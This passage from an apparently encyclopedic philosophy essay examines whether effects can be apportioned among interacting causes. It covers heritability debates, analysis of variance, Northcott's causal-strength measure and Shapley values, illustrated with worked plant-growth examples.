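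The problem can be present even when the shares total 100%. Suppose the plant table gave cases of a disease per 1,000 people. Among people with both risk factors, removing the first factor would prevent 12 of the 26 cases, or 46%, and removing the second would prevent 14, or 54%. These shares total 100%, even though 10 of the 26 cases would have occurred with neither factor.

One response is to accept that the causes' shares need not add up to 100%. *The causal pie model* (2014) retells an example from the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman, in which a light needs a bulb, a wire, a switch, a power grid and a power source. If any one is missing, there is no light, so each is 100% responsible and the system contains "500% causality". Rothman saw no limit to the sum. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* (2023) instead proposes weights that add up to 100%, but it assigns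 them to classes of causal pies, which are sets of causes that are sufficient together. This avoids both counting a case twice and dividing it among the causes in a set.

Levine agrees with the statistician Oscar Kempthorne that partitioning causality is meaningless when several causes act together. She thinks the attributable fraction can still be useful as an estimate of how much disease we could prevent, provided we can name an intervention that would do it. Removing obesity by changing people's diets would affect mortality differently from removing it by liposuction. The choice of comparison can also make the fraction almost uninformative. For example, researchers could report an attributable fraction of 100% for breast cancer by treating being over 15 as a risk factor.

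These cautions also apply to Sober's test. "Without gravity" has a fairly clear meaning because a force can be zero, but "without Jane's genes" has no clear meaning until we choose the genes she would have had instead.

### Is a common currency what matters?

Northcott thinks that an effect can sometimes be apportioned among its causes in individual cases, and argues that Sober has picked the wrong condition. He thinks apportioning depends on whether the effects of the causes are separable, meaning that at least one cause could produce some of the effect by itself. Gravity and electricity meet this condition, but genes and environment do not, because neither could produce any height alone.

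In Northcott's first example, two bolts of lightning strike a pool of chemicals together and set off a reaction that neither could have triggered alone. The bolts have a common currency in energy, and one is larger, but Northcott says we can't give the larger bolt more credit, because there would have been no reaction if either bolt had been missing. He seems right about this, but the example doesn't refute Sober's conjecture, which is that a common currency is necessary, not that it is sufficient.

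His other example is a more serious challenge. A man calls his small dog, and as it starts to walk back, a gust of wind blows it toward him. The call and the wind have no common currency, since the call works through the dog's brain and the wind pushes its body. Still, we can compare them by asking how far the dog would have moved without the call and how far without the wind.

This comparison works only because the causes in the example are independent. If the dog walked 3 metres and the wind blew it another 2, then 3 and 2 are both the differences and the contributions. But if the gust also frightened the dog into running, removing the wind would remove both the distance it blew the dog and some of the distance the dog ran, and we would again count some of the distance twice. The same problem arises in the plant table. G and fertilizer are separable in Northcott's sense, because each adds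 some height to a plant that has neither, but the losses of 12 and 14 still aren't shares of 16. Separability lets us measure differences, which Sober never denied we could do.

Sober can also reply that the dog example does have a common currency, metres travelled. We could film the dog and, at least roughly, separate the ground it covered with its legs from the ground it covered in the air. Northcott would probably answer that any two causes of the same effect have a common currency in this weak sense. He suspects that force is no better, because we may be able to measure it only through acceleration. That seems hasty, because the source laws let us calculate each force from masses and charges before we observe the particle's motion. We have no comparable laws for calculating centimetres of height from genes.

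A worse problem for Sober is that causes may have a common currency that doesn't answer the question we were asking. We could in principle trace where the atoms in Jane's body came from. Nearly all of them came from food, water and air, and only a minute fraction from the egg and sperm. By this count her environment contributed almost all of her mass, but we learn nothing from that about nature and nurture. Measuring Lewontin's wall in litres of brick and mortar raises the same problem. Sober's phrase about the way causes produce their effects presumably rules such cases out, but it gives us no way to recognize the right currency.

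Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*, turn this into a general argument. They imagine that one co-author had the guiding idea, another put in most of the hours, and another wrote most of the words. If asked who contributed more, they would want to know "contributed more what?" Words, hours and ideas each matter for some purpose, and Baron and colleagues see no reason to treat any one of them as the amount of causing.

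Their paper also separates how much of an effect something caused from how much it caused the effect. In an example they take from the philosopher Carolina Sartorio, three people each release ten litres of toxic liquid. All of the first person's liquid reaches a lake, all of the second's evaporates, and a single drop of the third's reaches the lake. We can say that the first person caused more of the pollution than the third without supposing that one was more of a cause than the other. This suggests a modest reading of Sober, on which "contribution" has a clear meaning when the effect consists of some quantity, like pollutant in a lake, that arrives from identifiable sources. Where there is no such quantity, as with Jane's height, he gives the word no other meaning, so his claim that the question has no answer almost follows from the definition.

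"Contribute" could also have a meaning that doesn't involve amounts. McDonnell's *Making a Contribution and Making a Difference* separates a notion of causation that ignores what we find relevant or salient from one that takes it into account. On the first notion, we might say that Jane's genes and environment both contributed to her height simply because both were among its causes. We can also compare causes without using amounts. Ferreira Ruiz and Umerez describe the philosopher James Woodward's comparison between a radio's tuning dial and its on/off switch. Both are necessary for hearing a particular station, but the dial gives much finer control over which station we hear. It would be odd to conclude from this that the dial produced most of the sound.

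### Do Sober and Lewontin disagree?

Lewontin and Sober may agree about additive causes, even though Lewontin makes an exception for them and Sober says that additivity doesn't give us an intrinsic answer. Lewontin's exception concerns differences between genotypes, and Sober could agree that G makes a difference of 7 units throughout the additive plant table. They disagree only if Lewontin also thinks that 7 of the 26 units in the tallest plant belong to G itself, rather than to the difference between G and the genotype it replaced. Lewontin's wall example doesn't settle whether he thinks so, because the two men laying bricks are independent and also have a common currency.

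Lewontin's and Sober's accounts disagree more clearly when the bricklayers interact. Suppose one man lays 500 bricks a day alone and the other lays 400, but they get in each other's way when they work together, and lay 420 and 300. Without the first man the wall would have 320 fewer bricks, and without the second it would have 220 fewer, so the differences add up to 540 in a wall of 720. Lewontin's general statement implies that we can't assign an amount to each cause, because they interact, but we can still count the bricks each man laid. Sober's account gets this case right. It also suggests that the man mixing mortar was hard to compare with the bricklayer because he supplied no bricks, whether or not their work interacted.

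## Defences of apportioning relative to a population or a comparison

Neither Lewontin nor Sober thinks Jane's genes supplied a definite number of her 160 centimetres. But a farmer choosing between seeds and fertilizer, or a researcher deciding which causes of cancer to study, may not need such a number. Some philosophers defend more limited comparisons between causes, which hold only for one population or only against a named alternative.

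### Causes within a population

In *Heritability and Causality*, the philosopher Neven Sesardic (1993) argues that critics have greatly exaggerated the obstacles to explaining human behaviour by genes. They object that heritability is strictly valid only for one population, and that interactions and correlations between genes and environment confound it. He replies that, so far as these objections work, they may weaken environmental explanations of behaviour even more.

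The plant table supports part of this reply. When the farmer fertilized 90% of the plants instead of half, the environment's share of the variance fell from 52% to 18%. Anyone who rejects the 32% for genes because it depends on the population must also reject the 52% for fertilizer. But this objection applies equally to both sides, and the table doesn't show that the environmentalist's position is worse.

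Oftedal (2005), in *Heritability and Genetic Causation*, attributes four claims to Sesardic: an analysis limited to one population can still be causal, its results carry over to similar environments even without additivity, additivity is not that rare, and heritability is useful in several kinds of research.

She finds the claim about causation convincing. To show that one factor causes another in a given setting, we need to show only that a difference in the first makes a difference to the second in that setting. For example, the farmer spread the fertilizer without regard to genotype, so giving G to the plants that lack it would make them 7 units taller on average in the evenly mixed field, and 11 units taller in the field where 90% of the plants receive fertilizer. Both figures correctly describe what G causes. A drug's average effect among the patients in a clinical trial is the same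 kind of fact, and we don't dismiss it as a mere correlation because other patients might respond differently.

G's average effect of 7 units is easier to defend than its 32% share of the variance, though. If slugs stunted plants at random throughout the field, G would still add 7 units on average, but its share of the variance would fall because the total variance would rise.

Sesardic's claim about similar environments also looks reasonable for the plants. If the farmer fertilizes 55% of them instead of 50%, heritability rises only from 32% to 35%. Oftedal objects that we can rarely tell which environments are similar. The conditions that influence IQ may differ substantially between families of the same social class, and a difference that looks small may have a large effect. We know what fertilizer does to the plants and how many of them get it, but we don't have the same knowledge about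 the conditions in families.

She thinks that Lewontin and Sesardic disagree partly because they have different concepts of genetic causation. She adapts the philosopher Fred Dretske's distinction between triggering and structuring causes. When someone presses a key and a cursor moves, the key press is the triggering cause. The wiring and the software are structuring causes, which we normally treat as background. In a heritability study, genetic differences are the triggering causes, while the range of environments and the pathways of development are the structuring causes. Sesardic holds this background fixed and asks what the genetic differences do, whereas Lewontin asks what happens when the background changes and won't call a result causal unless it holds in other relevant situations.

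This explains why each can be right about the same field. The choice between their concepts usually depends on the purpose. People have cited the high heritability of IQ as a reason not to spend money on schools for children with low scores. That argument relies on a prediction about schools that may not exist yet, so it requires Lewontin's more demanding concept. Oftedal contrasts this with Sesardic's example of cancer research, where a heritability estimate can help researchers choose which causes to study further, and they lose less if the figure would be different elsewhere. She concludes that Lewontin identified real limits but was wrong to call the method totally useless, and suspects that he was thinking mainly of IQ.

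The philosopher Jonathan Egeland similarly argues that heritability can depend on the population and still provide causal information. Bourrat lists several other philosophers who defend its use in explanations.

### When genes change the environment

The causal reading of the field relied on a farmer who ignored genotype. If certain genotypes tend to occur in certain environments, the variance has another term, even when the causes are additive:

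trait variance = genetic variance + environmental variance + 2 × covariance

The covariance is positive when genotypes that raise a trait tend to occur in environments that also raise it. In *Interpreting Heritability Causally*, Lynch and Bourrat (2017) ask when this extra term should count as genetic.

Parents with high IQs may pass on their genes and also provide a home that helps their children learn. Geneticists call this passive covariance, because the child did nothing to bring it about. In reactive covariance, other people respond to a child's genetic traits. The sociologist Christopher Jencks and his colleagues imagined a nation that refuses to send red-haired children to school, so that genes for red hair lower reading scores. In active covariance, people seek out their own environments. Lynch and Bourrat imagine a gene that makes children enjoy the musty smell of books. These children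 surround themselves with books, read more and do better on IQ tests.

Most writers attribute the red-haired children's low scores to the environment, but some would count the book lovers' high scores as genetic. Lynch and Bourrat think this is inconsistent. They count both as genetic because in each case a genetic difference changes the environment, which then changes the trait. They exclude the passive case because the child's own genotype didn't produce the home.

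To justify this, they follow the biologist David Haig and redefine the environment as whatever the genotypes being compared have in common. Red-haired children and others don't have schooling in common, so the red-haired children's lack of schooling counts as an effect of their genotype.

It follows that if people bully red-haired children and the bullying lowers their IQ scores, the bullying contributes to the heritability of IQ. Lynch and Bourrat accept this, and think it sounds wrong only because we tend to take "heritable" to mean that nobody can change the trait or that nobody is to blame for it. Heritability implies neither, since a change in the law could get the red-haired children into school.

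They also consider a rival rule, which counts a cause as genetic only if no available change in the environment would alter the trait. Muscular dystrophy would count as genetic under this rule, but the red-haired children's reading scores would not. They admit that the rule is systematic, but reject it because no accepted definition of a gene includes such a condition. This is not a very strong reason, because the dispute is about how to report a variance, and a school board would find the rival rule more informative.

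Their formula also doesn't quite follow their own principle. It adds the covariance that originates in genotype to the genetic variance, then divides by the total. In the additive plants, G adds 7 units and fertilizer adds 9. If half the plants have G and the farmer fertilizes exactly those, the variance is 64, with 12.25 for G, 20.25 for fertilizer and 31.5 for the covariance. If the farmer chose the plants by their genotype, every difference in fertilizer originates in genotype, so the principle implies a heritability of 100%. The formula gives 68%, because it leaves the 20.25 for fertilizer out of the numerator.

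These equations also have no interaction term, which matters more for the plant table. Lynch and Bourrat propose a rule for assigning the covariance, but it can't be used to assign the 10 units that appear only when G and fertilizer are together.

### Rats in three kinds of cage

If interactions were usually small, this gap might not matter much in practice. According to *Causation in the Nature-Nurture Debate* (Tabery 2007), the statistician R. A. Fisher came to believe that they were usually small soon after he began to develop the analysis of variance. In 1923 he and his colleague Mackenzie compared potato varieties under different fertilizers and found that the departures from additivity were no greater than chance would produce. Jensen, Sesardic and the animal breeder Jay Lush later agreed that such interactions were rare.

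The best-known counterexample is an experiment on rats. Cooper and Zubek (1958), in *Effects of enriched and restricted early environments on the learning ability*, used two strains, "bright" and "dull", which breeders had created by selecting rats for good or bad performance in mazes. Some of the rats grew up in cages with ramps, slides, mirrors, bells and marbles. Others had only a food box and a water pan, and a third group had ordinary laboratory cages. The rats then had to find their way through a series of mazes to food. Each time a rat strayed from the correct path across a marked line, it scored an error. Tabery gives the average scores:

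| Cage | Bright rats | Dull rats | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted | 169.69 | 169.56 | −0.13 |
| Normal | 117.00 | 164.00 | 47.00 |
| Enriched | 111.25 | 119.67 | 8.42 |

Cooper and Zubek had expected the bright strain to outperform the dull strain in every environment. It clearly did so only in the normal cages, where the breeders had selected it. Tabery points out that the dull rats made fewer errors in the restricted cages, but a difference of 0.13 in about 170 errors is better described as a tie.

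The variance of these six averages is 680. Tabery calculates that strain accounts for 85 of it (12.5%), cage for 490 (72%) and interaction for 105 (15%). These figures leave out the differences among rats of the same strain in the same kind of cage. Interaction has a larger share than strain, but either percentage would be a poor summary of the table. If we leave out the restricted cages, strain's share rises to 43%. Within any one kind of cage, strain's share is 100% because only strain differs, but the variance it accounts for is 552 in the normal cages and practically zero in the restricted ones.

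Tabery also reports that Cooper and Zubek suggested a mechanism, based on the psychologist Donald Hebb's proposal that varied stimulation early in life builds up groups of connected brain cells. They supposed that the bright rats needed less stimulation for this than the dull rats, so normal cages provided enough for the bright rats but not for the dull ones. A threshold like this would explain why enrichment helped only the dull rats and restriction harmed only the bright ones, whereas from the interaction variance of 105 we can learn only that the effects don't add.

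The experiment is a good reason to distrust Sesardic's appeal to similar environments, because a researcher who knew only the normal cages could not have foreseen the tie in the restricted ones. It is weaker evidence about how often strong interactions occur, because the breeders had chosen extreme strains and the researchers extreme cages.

### Does a small interaction term mean a small interaction?

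Nobody can run Cooper and Zubek's experiment on humans. Oftedal complains that Sesardic offers no direct evidence of additivity in human behaviour. He cites researchers who say that departures from additivity are hard to find, and so shifts the burden of proof onto his critics. She thinks the experiments on plants and animals show that several simple traits are nonadditive, but considers it an open question whether human behaviour is too.

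The psychologist Douglas Wahlsten argued that failing to find an interaction is weak evidence that none exists. In *Insensitivity of the analysis of variance to heredity-environment interaction* (1990), he compared several simple models in which heredity and environment interact, and found that an analysis of variance often failed to detect the interaction. The method has much less power to detect interactions than main effects, so it is more likely to miss a real interaction than a real main effect. Yet researchers in fields such as human behaviour genetics commonly treated the causes as additive when the interaction was not significant.

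The plant example shows why. Suppose G adds 5 units without fertilizer and 9 with it, half the plants have G, and half of each group gets fertilizer. G's average effect is 7, and the interaction is the difference of 4 between its two effects. We estimate the average effect by comparing the plants that have G with those that don't. To estimate the interaction, we have to estimate G's effect separately in fertilized and unfertilized plants and subtract one from the other, which doubles the random error. Because the interaction is also smaller than the average effect, we need about 12 times as many plants to detect it as reliably. A study with enough plants to find G's average effect could easily miss that fertilizer almost doubles the effect of G.

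*Gene-environment interactions*, an essay subtitled "ubiquitous yet undetectable", defines an interaction with a much more extreme example. A genetic variant adds 2 points to a trait and an environment adds 3, but together they add 50. An interaction that large would be hard to overlook. If most real interactions are closer to the 5 and 9 in the plant example, they could be common and still rarely be detected in studies.

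Better measurement would not fully solve the problem, because the analysis of variance can assign most of an interaction to the main effects. Suppose that G and fertilizer each do nothing alone but add 10 units together, so the heights are 10, 10, 10 and 20. The causes couldn't interact more completely than this. The interaction's share of the variance nevertheless depends on how common the two factors are, even if we measure every plant perfectly:

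| Plants with each factor | Variance for G | Variance for E | Variance for interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 9% | 82% |
| 50% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 90% | 47% | 47% | 5% |

When most plants have both factors, an analysis of variance assigns about 95% of the variance to main effects, although neither factor has any effect by itself. This is because a plant with G nearly always has fertilizer too, so G nearly always makes a difference.

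The same thing happens when genes interact with one another. *Beneath the surface of the sum* simulates traits in which every genetic variant acts only by interacting with other variants, then estimates narrow heritability, the additive part. Most of the heritability still looks additive. Finding that most genetic variance is additive therefore doesn't show that the genes act additively, as *The Genetic Architecture of Quantitative Traits Cannot Be Inferred from Variance Component Analysis* (2016) also concludes. So even if Sesardic were right that interaction terms are usually small, it would not follow that the interactions themselves are small.

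Breeders can reasonably answer that they need only the variance. *The Genetic Architecture of Quantitative Traits Cannot Be Inferred from Variance Component Analysis* explains that additive variance determines how quickly a population responds to selection in the short term, and breeders can use it without knowing what the underlying genes do. Sesardic cites a reply to Wahlsten in which the geneticist James Crow asked how important it is to detect interaction. It may not be very important to a breeder who wants taller plants next year in the same sort of field. It matters more to someone who plans to change the conditions, because the 5% in the last row of the table applies to a population where hardly anyone lacks either factor, and a new policy might change that.

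### Changing the scale

Tabery describes a second line of defence, which Fisher, Lush, Jensen and Sesardic all used. If an interaction does turn up, we can often remove it by measuring the outcome on a different scale.

Rescaling can remove some interactions but not others. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2012) call an interaction removable if we can undo it with a monotonic transformation, one that stretches or squeezes the scale but keeps the outcomes in order. The interaction in the plant table is removable, because if we relabel the heights 10, 12, 14 and 26 as 0, 1, 2 and 3, G adds 1 point with or without fertilizer, and fertilizer adds 2 points with or without G. The interaction in Lewontin's crossing lines is not removable, because the two strains change places however we stretch the scale. The two strains of rat were equal in the restricted cages and 47 errors apart in another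 kind of cage. If that tie is exact, no stretching can make the difference between the strains the same in both.

How much changing the scale helps depends on whether we had a reason to use the original one. Maze errors and IQ scores have no obvious natural unit, so Sesardic has a fair point that a removable interaction in IQ might reveal more about how psychologists score the test than about development. But a farmer who sells plants by height has a reason to measure height. The one point that G adds on the new scale equals 2 units of height for an unfertilized plant and 12 for a fertilized one, so the farmer has to undo the transformation before deciding what to buy. *Insensitivity of the analysis of variance to heredity-environment interaction* similarly objects that transforming data to reduce interaction drastically changes the causal model and may hide relationships that are useful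 in practice.

### Northcott's comparison

Northcott gives up variance shares altogether. Northcott (2008), in *Can ANOVA Measure Causal Strength?*, defines the strength of a cause as the difference between what happened and what would have happened if the cause had been at some other level:

strength of C = E(C1 and W) − E(C0 and W)

E is the effect, such as a plant's height. (In the plant table, E stands for fertilizer instead.) C1 is the actual level of the cause, C0 is the level we compare it with, and W stands for the background conditions. W must be the same in both terms, as in a controlled experiment. If we changed the fertilizer and moved the plant to better soil at the same time, we would learn only their combined effect.

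Under this definition, a cause's strength depends on both C0 and W, so a cause has no single strength, even for one effect. Northcott considers this an advantage and illustrates it with invented heights for three breeds of plant and three fertilizers.

| | GM breed | Normal breed | Old breed | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive fertilizer | 85 | 80 | 75 | 80 |
| Average fertilizer | 55 | 50 | 45 | 50 |
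| Cheap fertilizer | 25 | 20 | 15 | 20 |
| Mean | 55 | 50 | 45 | 50 |

The table is additive and all nine combinations are equally common, so this should be an easy case for the analysis of variance. Squaring the main effect of fertilizer for each plant and adding the results gives a sum of squares of 5400. The same calculation for breed gives 150, so by this measure fertilizer is 36 times as important.

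Suppose the farmer has money for one improvement, and can change either the mix of fertilizers or the mix of breeds. At present each fertilizer and each breed covers a third of the plants. Northcott calculates how several changes would affect the average height.

| Change | New mix | Gain in average height |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better fertilizer | 40% expensive, 30% average, 30% cheap | 3 |
| Much better fertilizer | 50% expensive, 25% average, 25% cheap | 7.5 |
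| More of the GM breed | two thirds GM, one sixth normal, one sixth old | 2.5 |
| Only the GM breed | 100% GM | 5 |

If the same budget would buy either much better fertilizer or more of the GM breed, the farmer should buy the fertilizer and gain 7.5 units instead of 2.5. If the choice is between slightly better fertilizer and an entirely GM crop, the farmer should change the breed and gain 5 units instead of 3. The sums of squares are 5400 and 150 in both cases, because they measure how much the existing fertilizers and breeds vary in their effects.

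This is stronger than Lewontin's warning about populations. He thought an analysis of variance could show how causes work in the exceptional case where they are additive. Here the causes are additive and the farmer has measured the whole population, yet relying on the ratio of 36 to 1 would still lead the farmer to the wrong purchase in one of the two cases.

Northcott accepts that some questions are not about average height. A farmer who supplies a firm that wants uniform plants might care about the variance itself, and could then make it the effect in the formula. Northcott objects that researchers who use the analysis of variance commit themselves to variance even when they care about height, yield or weight. The formula can also require less data. To find the strength of one fertilizer relative to another for one breed, we need only two of the table's nine cells.

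### One plant and a named alternative

The formula also works for a single plant, so Northcott doubts the truism that nobody can apportion responsibility for an individual's traits between genes and environment. For the 85-unit plant, which is GM and received expensive fertilizer, the fertilizer made a difference of 30 units compared with average fertilizer, and the breed made a difference of 5 units compared with the normal breed. Both differences are facts about this plant once we have named the alternatives.

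He attributes the truism to an unstated choice of comparison. When people say that genes and environment are both necessary, they are comparing the plant with one that has no genes, or with one that has no air or water. Neither would grow, so each cause gets a strength of 85. With other comparisons, the two strengths would usually differ.

Northcott adds that it may make perfect sense to call this plant's genotype more responsible than its fertilizer for its height. His own numbers support this only if we bring in an alternative from outside the table. The smallest difference that expensive fertilizer makes to a GM plant is 30, and the largest difference that the GM breed makes to a plant with expensive fertilizer is 10. The claim would be true if the farmer's only other fertilizer were nearly as good as the expensive one. That comparison is legitimate, but it shows how much the answer depends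 on which alternative someone chooses.

Sober could accept all of this. He denied that Jane's genes contributed an amount independent of any comparison, and Northcott denies that too when he says there is no canonical way to apportion responsibility. They disagree mainly about whether a difference relative to a chosen alternative should be called apportioning.

The name seems fair in the additive table. A normal plant with average fertilizer is 50 units tall, 35 less than the plant we started with. Fertilizer makes a difference of 30 units and breed a difference of 5, which add up to 35. We have divided the gap between the two plants, but not the first plant's full height of 85 units.

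This division fails when causes interact. Northcott says his formula handles interactions naturally and easily, and it does give a correct answer for each cause in each background. For the tallest plant in the plant table, those answers are losses of 12 and 14 units, which add up to more than the 16 units it gained from having both factors. For a relative measure, he suggests expressing each strength as a fraction of the total effect, but these fractions overlap in the same way.

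The strengths can still rank the two causes. Fertilizer comes out 2 units ahead of G whether we remove each factor from the tallest plant, for losses of 14 and 12, or add each to an untreated plant, for gains of 4 and 2. Both rankings depend on whether a plant with only fertilizer is taller than a plant with only G, so they must agree when there are two causes, each either present or absent.

With three causes, the ranking can change depending on whether we add factors or remove them. Suppose the farmer also has a lamp. It does nothing for an untreated plant, which stays at 10 units, but under the lamp a plant with G alone reaches 20, a plant with fertilizer alone reaches 16, and a plant with both reaches 30. If we add one factor to an untreated plant in the dark, fertilizer ranks first, since it adds 4 units and G adds 2. If we remove one factor from a plant that has all three, G ranks first,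 since the plant loses 14 units without G and 10 without fertilizer. Northcott would treat the lamp as part of W, and would want to know whether it was on before ranking anything. That is enough to determine which factor the farmer should protect first, but it doesn't divide up the 20 units that the three factors added together, because the losses are 14 for G, 10 for fertilizer and 4 for the lamp, which sum to 28.

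## The case for Shapley values

We can also build the plant up one factor at a time instead of taking factors away from the finished plant. The gains then always add up to the right total, but each factor's gain depends on the order in which we add the factors. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley solved the same problem for games in which players earn money by working together. His solution averages what each player adds over every possible order of joining.

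Without the lamp there are two orders. G's average is (2 + 12) / 2 = 7 and the fertilizer's is (14 + 4) / 2 = 9. These averages add up to the 16 units the plant gained. With the lamp there are six orders.

| Order | Added by G | Added by fertilizer | Added by lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| G, fertilizer, lamp | 2 | 14 | 4 |
| G, lamp, fertilizer | 2 | 10 | 8 |
| Fertilizer, G, lamp | 12 | 4 | 4 |
| Fertilizer, lamp, G | 14 | 4 | 2 |
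| Lamp, G, fertilizer | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Lamp, fertilizer, G | 14 | 6 | 0 |
| Average | 9 | 8 | 3 |

Every row adds up to 20, so the averages do too. These averages are the Shapley values of the three factors.

To write the rule generally, let v(S) be the gain when only the causes in the set S are present, so that v is 0 for the empty set. With n causes, the Shapley value of cause i is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

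The sum runs over every set S of causes that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of causes in S. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i, and the last bracket is what i adds to S. G comes first in two of the six orders, so the 2 units it adds on its own have a weight of 1/3. The 12 units it adds to a plant with only fertilizer have a weight of 1/6.

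In *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, Shapley (1967) describes the value as a player's expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random. One of his examples divides a crop between land and labour, which is close to Lewontin's question about fertilizer and water. A landlord owns a field but does no work, and the peasants have no land, so neither side can grow anything alone. Suppose one peasant would harvest 6 tonnes from the field and two would harvest 9. The landlord adds 0, 6 or 9 tonnes depending on whether he joins first, second or last, so his share is the average, 5 tonnes, and each peasant gets 2. In a competitive labour market, each peasant would instead earn the 3 tonnes that the second worker adds, leaving 3 for the landlord.

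Shapley calls his result a "fair division". He assumes that the players measure their gains on the same scale and can transfer them freely, as with money or grain. This gives them a common currency for transferring gains, but not the kind Sober was looking for, because the landlord and the peasants don't each supply tonnes of grain that we could count.

### Four axioms and one rule

Taking an average may look like an arbitrary compromise. The main argument for it is that no other rule satisfies four requirements, which Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, call very compelling:

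- Efficiency: the shares add up to the total.
- Symmetry: two causes get equal shares if they always add the same amount to any set that contains neither.
- Dummy: a cause that never adds anything gets nothing.
- Linearity: if we add two games together, each cause's share in the combined game is the sum of its shares in the two.

(Lists differ slightly. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* entry, for example, has three axioms.)

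The plant table shows why these requirements allow only one division. We can write the plant's gains as the sum of three simpler games. In the first, 2 units appear whenever G is present. Fertilizer is a dummy in this game, so G gets both units. In the second, 4 units appear whenever fertilizer is present, and fertilizer likewise gets all 4. In the third, 10 units appear only when both are present. G and fertilizer are interchangeable, so symmetry and efficiency give them 5 each. By linearity, G's share in the full game is 2 + 5 = 7 and fertilizer's is 4 + 5 = 9.

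The same argument works for any number of causes. *Fairness Analysis with Shapley-Owen Effects* (2024) explains that we can break every game down into such all-or-nothing games in exactly one way. The amount that appears only when every member of S is present is the dividend of S, which game theorists name after the economist John Harsanyi. We calculate it as an alternating sum over all the subsets T of S:

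d(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) × v(T)

The dividend for G and fertilizer together is 16 − 2 − 4 + 0 = 10. When the lamp is included as a third factor, the dividends are 2 for G, 4 for fertilizer, 0 for the lamp, 10 for G with fertilizer, 8 for G with the lamp and 2 for fertilizer with the lamp. These add up to 26, but the plant gains only 20 units from all three factors, so the dividend of the full set is 20 − 26 = −6.

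The Shapley value divides each dividend equally among the members of its set:

φ(i) = Σ d(S) / |S|, over every set S that contains i

G therefore gets 2 + 10/2 + 8/2 − 6/3 = 9, the same as its average over the six orders. *The Weighted Möbius Score* (2023) treats this equal division as a reason, independent of the axioms, to consider the rule fair.

*A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2021) also treats attribution as a problem of dividing up the interaction terms. It requires that an interaction between two features be assigned only to those two features. This principle alone would let us give G any part of the 10 units. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) points out that the Shapley value is unique only in satisfying all the axioms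 together.

*Unveil Sources of Uncertainty* (2025) describes one alternative, the proportional Shapley value, which divides each dividend in proportion to what the causes achieve alone. Since G adds 2 units alone and fertilizer adds 4, the 10 units from their interaction would split into 3.3 and 6.7, giving totals of 5.3 and 10.7. That seems at least as natural as an equal split, but it violates linearity.

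Suppose the farmer has a second plant, which gains 10 units from G and doesn't respond to fertilizer. The proportional rule gives G 15.3 of the 26 units and fertilizer 10.7 if we divide each plant's growth separately and add the results, but 19.5 and 6.5 if we add the two plants' heights first and then divide. The Shapley value gives G 17 and fertilizer 9 either way. Someone who wants to add up credit across plants, or across the decision trees in a model, therefore has a practical reason to accept linearity.

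The Shapley value can also be derived without assuming linearity. Young (1982), in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*, keeps efficiency and symmetry and adds a condition he calls strong monotonicity. If a game changes so that what a player adds to every set increases or stays the same, that player's share must not fall. Only the Shapley value satisfies all three conditions.

The proportional rule fails this test too. Suppose fertilizer alone added 8 units instead of 4, and both factors together added 20. G would still add 2 units without fertilizer and 12 with it. G's share under the proportional rule would nevertheless fall from 5.3 to 4, while its Shapley value would still be 7.

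*Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (Neyman, 1989) shows that we need to apply the axioms only to the game itself, its subgames, and whatever games we can build by adding and subtracting these. This helps answer the objection that the arguments above rely on imaginary games when we only want to divide the growth of one plant. For the plant, the subgames are the ones where only G or only fertilizer is available. Subtracting both from the full game leaves the 10 units that need both factors. The only imaginary game a sceptic has to accept is the one made up of those 10 units.

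### From regression to SHAP

Statisticians arrived at the same rule while trying to divide a regression's R², the proportion of variance in the outcome that the regression accounts for, among its predictors. When predictors are correlated, the amount one adds to R² depends on which others the regression already includes, even if their effects on the outcome don't interact.

Bell, Devanathan and Boyd write in *Efficient Shapley Performance Attribution for Least-Squares Regression* (2024) that researchers have independently rediscovered the averaging method many times, often without mentioning Shapley. A version by Lindeman and his co-authors dates from 1980. Kumar and colleagues trace the use of Shapley values in regression to the statistician William Kruskal in 1987 and to Lipovetsky and Conklin's *Analysis of regression in game theory approach* (2001). Lipovetsky and Conklin worried that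 correlations can make useful predictors appear to contribute a negative amount to R², and they report that Shapley values give consistent results.

Bell and colleagues illustrate the method with three correlated predictors. On held-out data, they find an R² of 0.81 with only the first predictor, 0.69 with only the second and 0.92 with both. The first two figures add up to far more than 0.92 because the predictors carry much of the same information. The Shapley values for the three predictors are 0.59, 0.47 and −0.14. The negative share is a little odd, since adding the third predictor to the other two leaves R² at 0.92, to two decimal places. It arises because a regression on the third predictor alone does worse than always predicting zero, and two of the six orders in which the predictors can be added begin with it.

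Engineers had a similar problem when they wanted to know how much of the uncertainty in a simulation's output came from each of several uncertain inputs. Owen and Prieur recommend Shapley values for this. They define v(S) as the variance in the output that we could predict by knowing the inputs in S. When the inputs are independent, each input gets its own variance component plus an equal share of every interaction it takes part in.

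In the evenly mixed field, the analysis of variance gave 12.25 to G, 20.25 to fertilizer and 6.25 to the interaction. Splitting the interaction equally adds 3.125 to each cause, so G gets 15.375, or 40% of the variance, and fertilizer gets 23.375, or 60%. Lewontin's objection still applies, because these shares depend on the population. If the farmer fertilizes 90% of the plants, G's share rises to 79%.

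Owen and Prieur are mainly interested in inputs that depend on each other. Existing ways of extending the analysis of variance to such inputs fail when some combinations never occur, and they can assign a negative importance to an input. Shapley values avoid both problems. If the farmer fertilizes only the plants with G, for example, we can predict every plant's height from either factor, so the two get equal shares. Owen and Prieur consider this reasonable. A less comfortable consequence of their approach is that an input the function doesn't use can still get a share if it is correlated with one that matters. If the output equals the first of two normally distributed inputs, and their correlation is 0.8, the second input gets 32% of the variance.

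All of these methods divide up a property of a whole dataset or population. *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) applied the same idea to a model's individual predictions. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) and made the method much better known.

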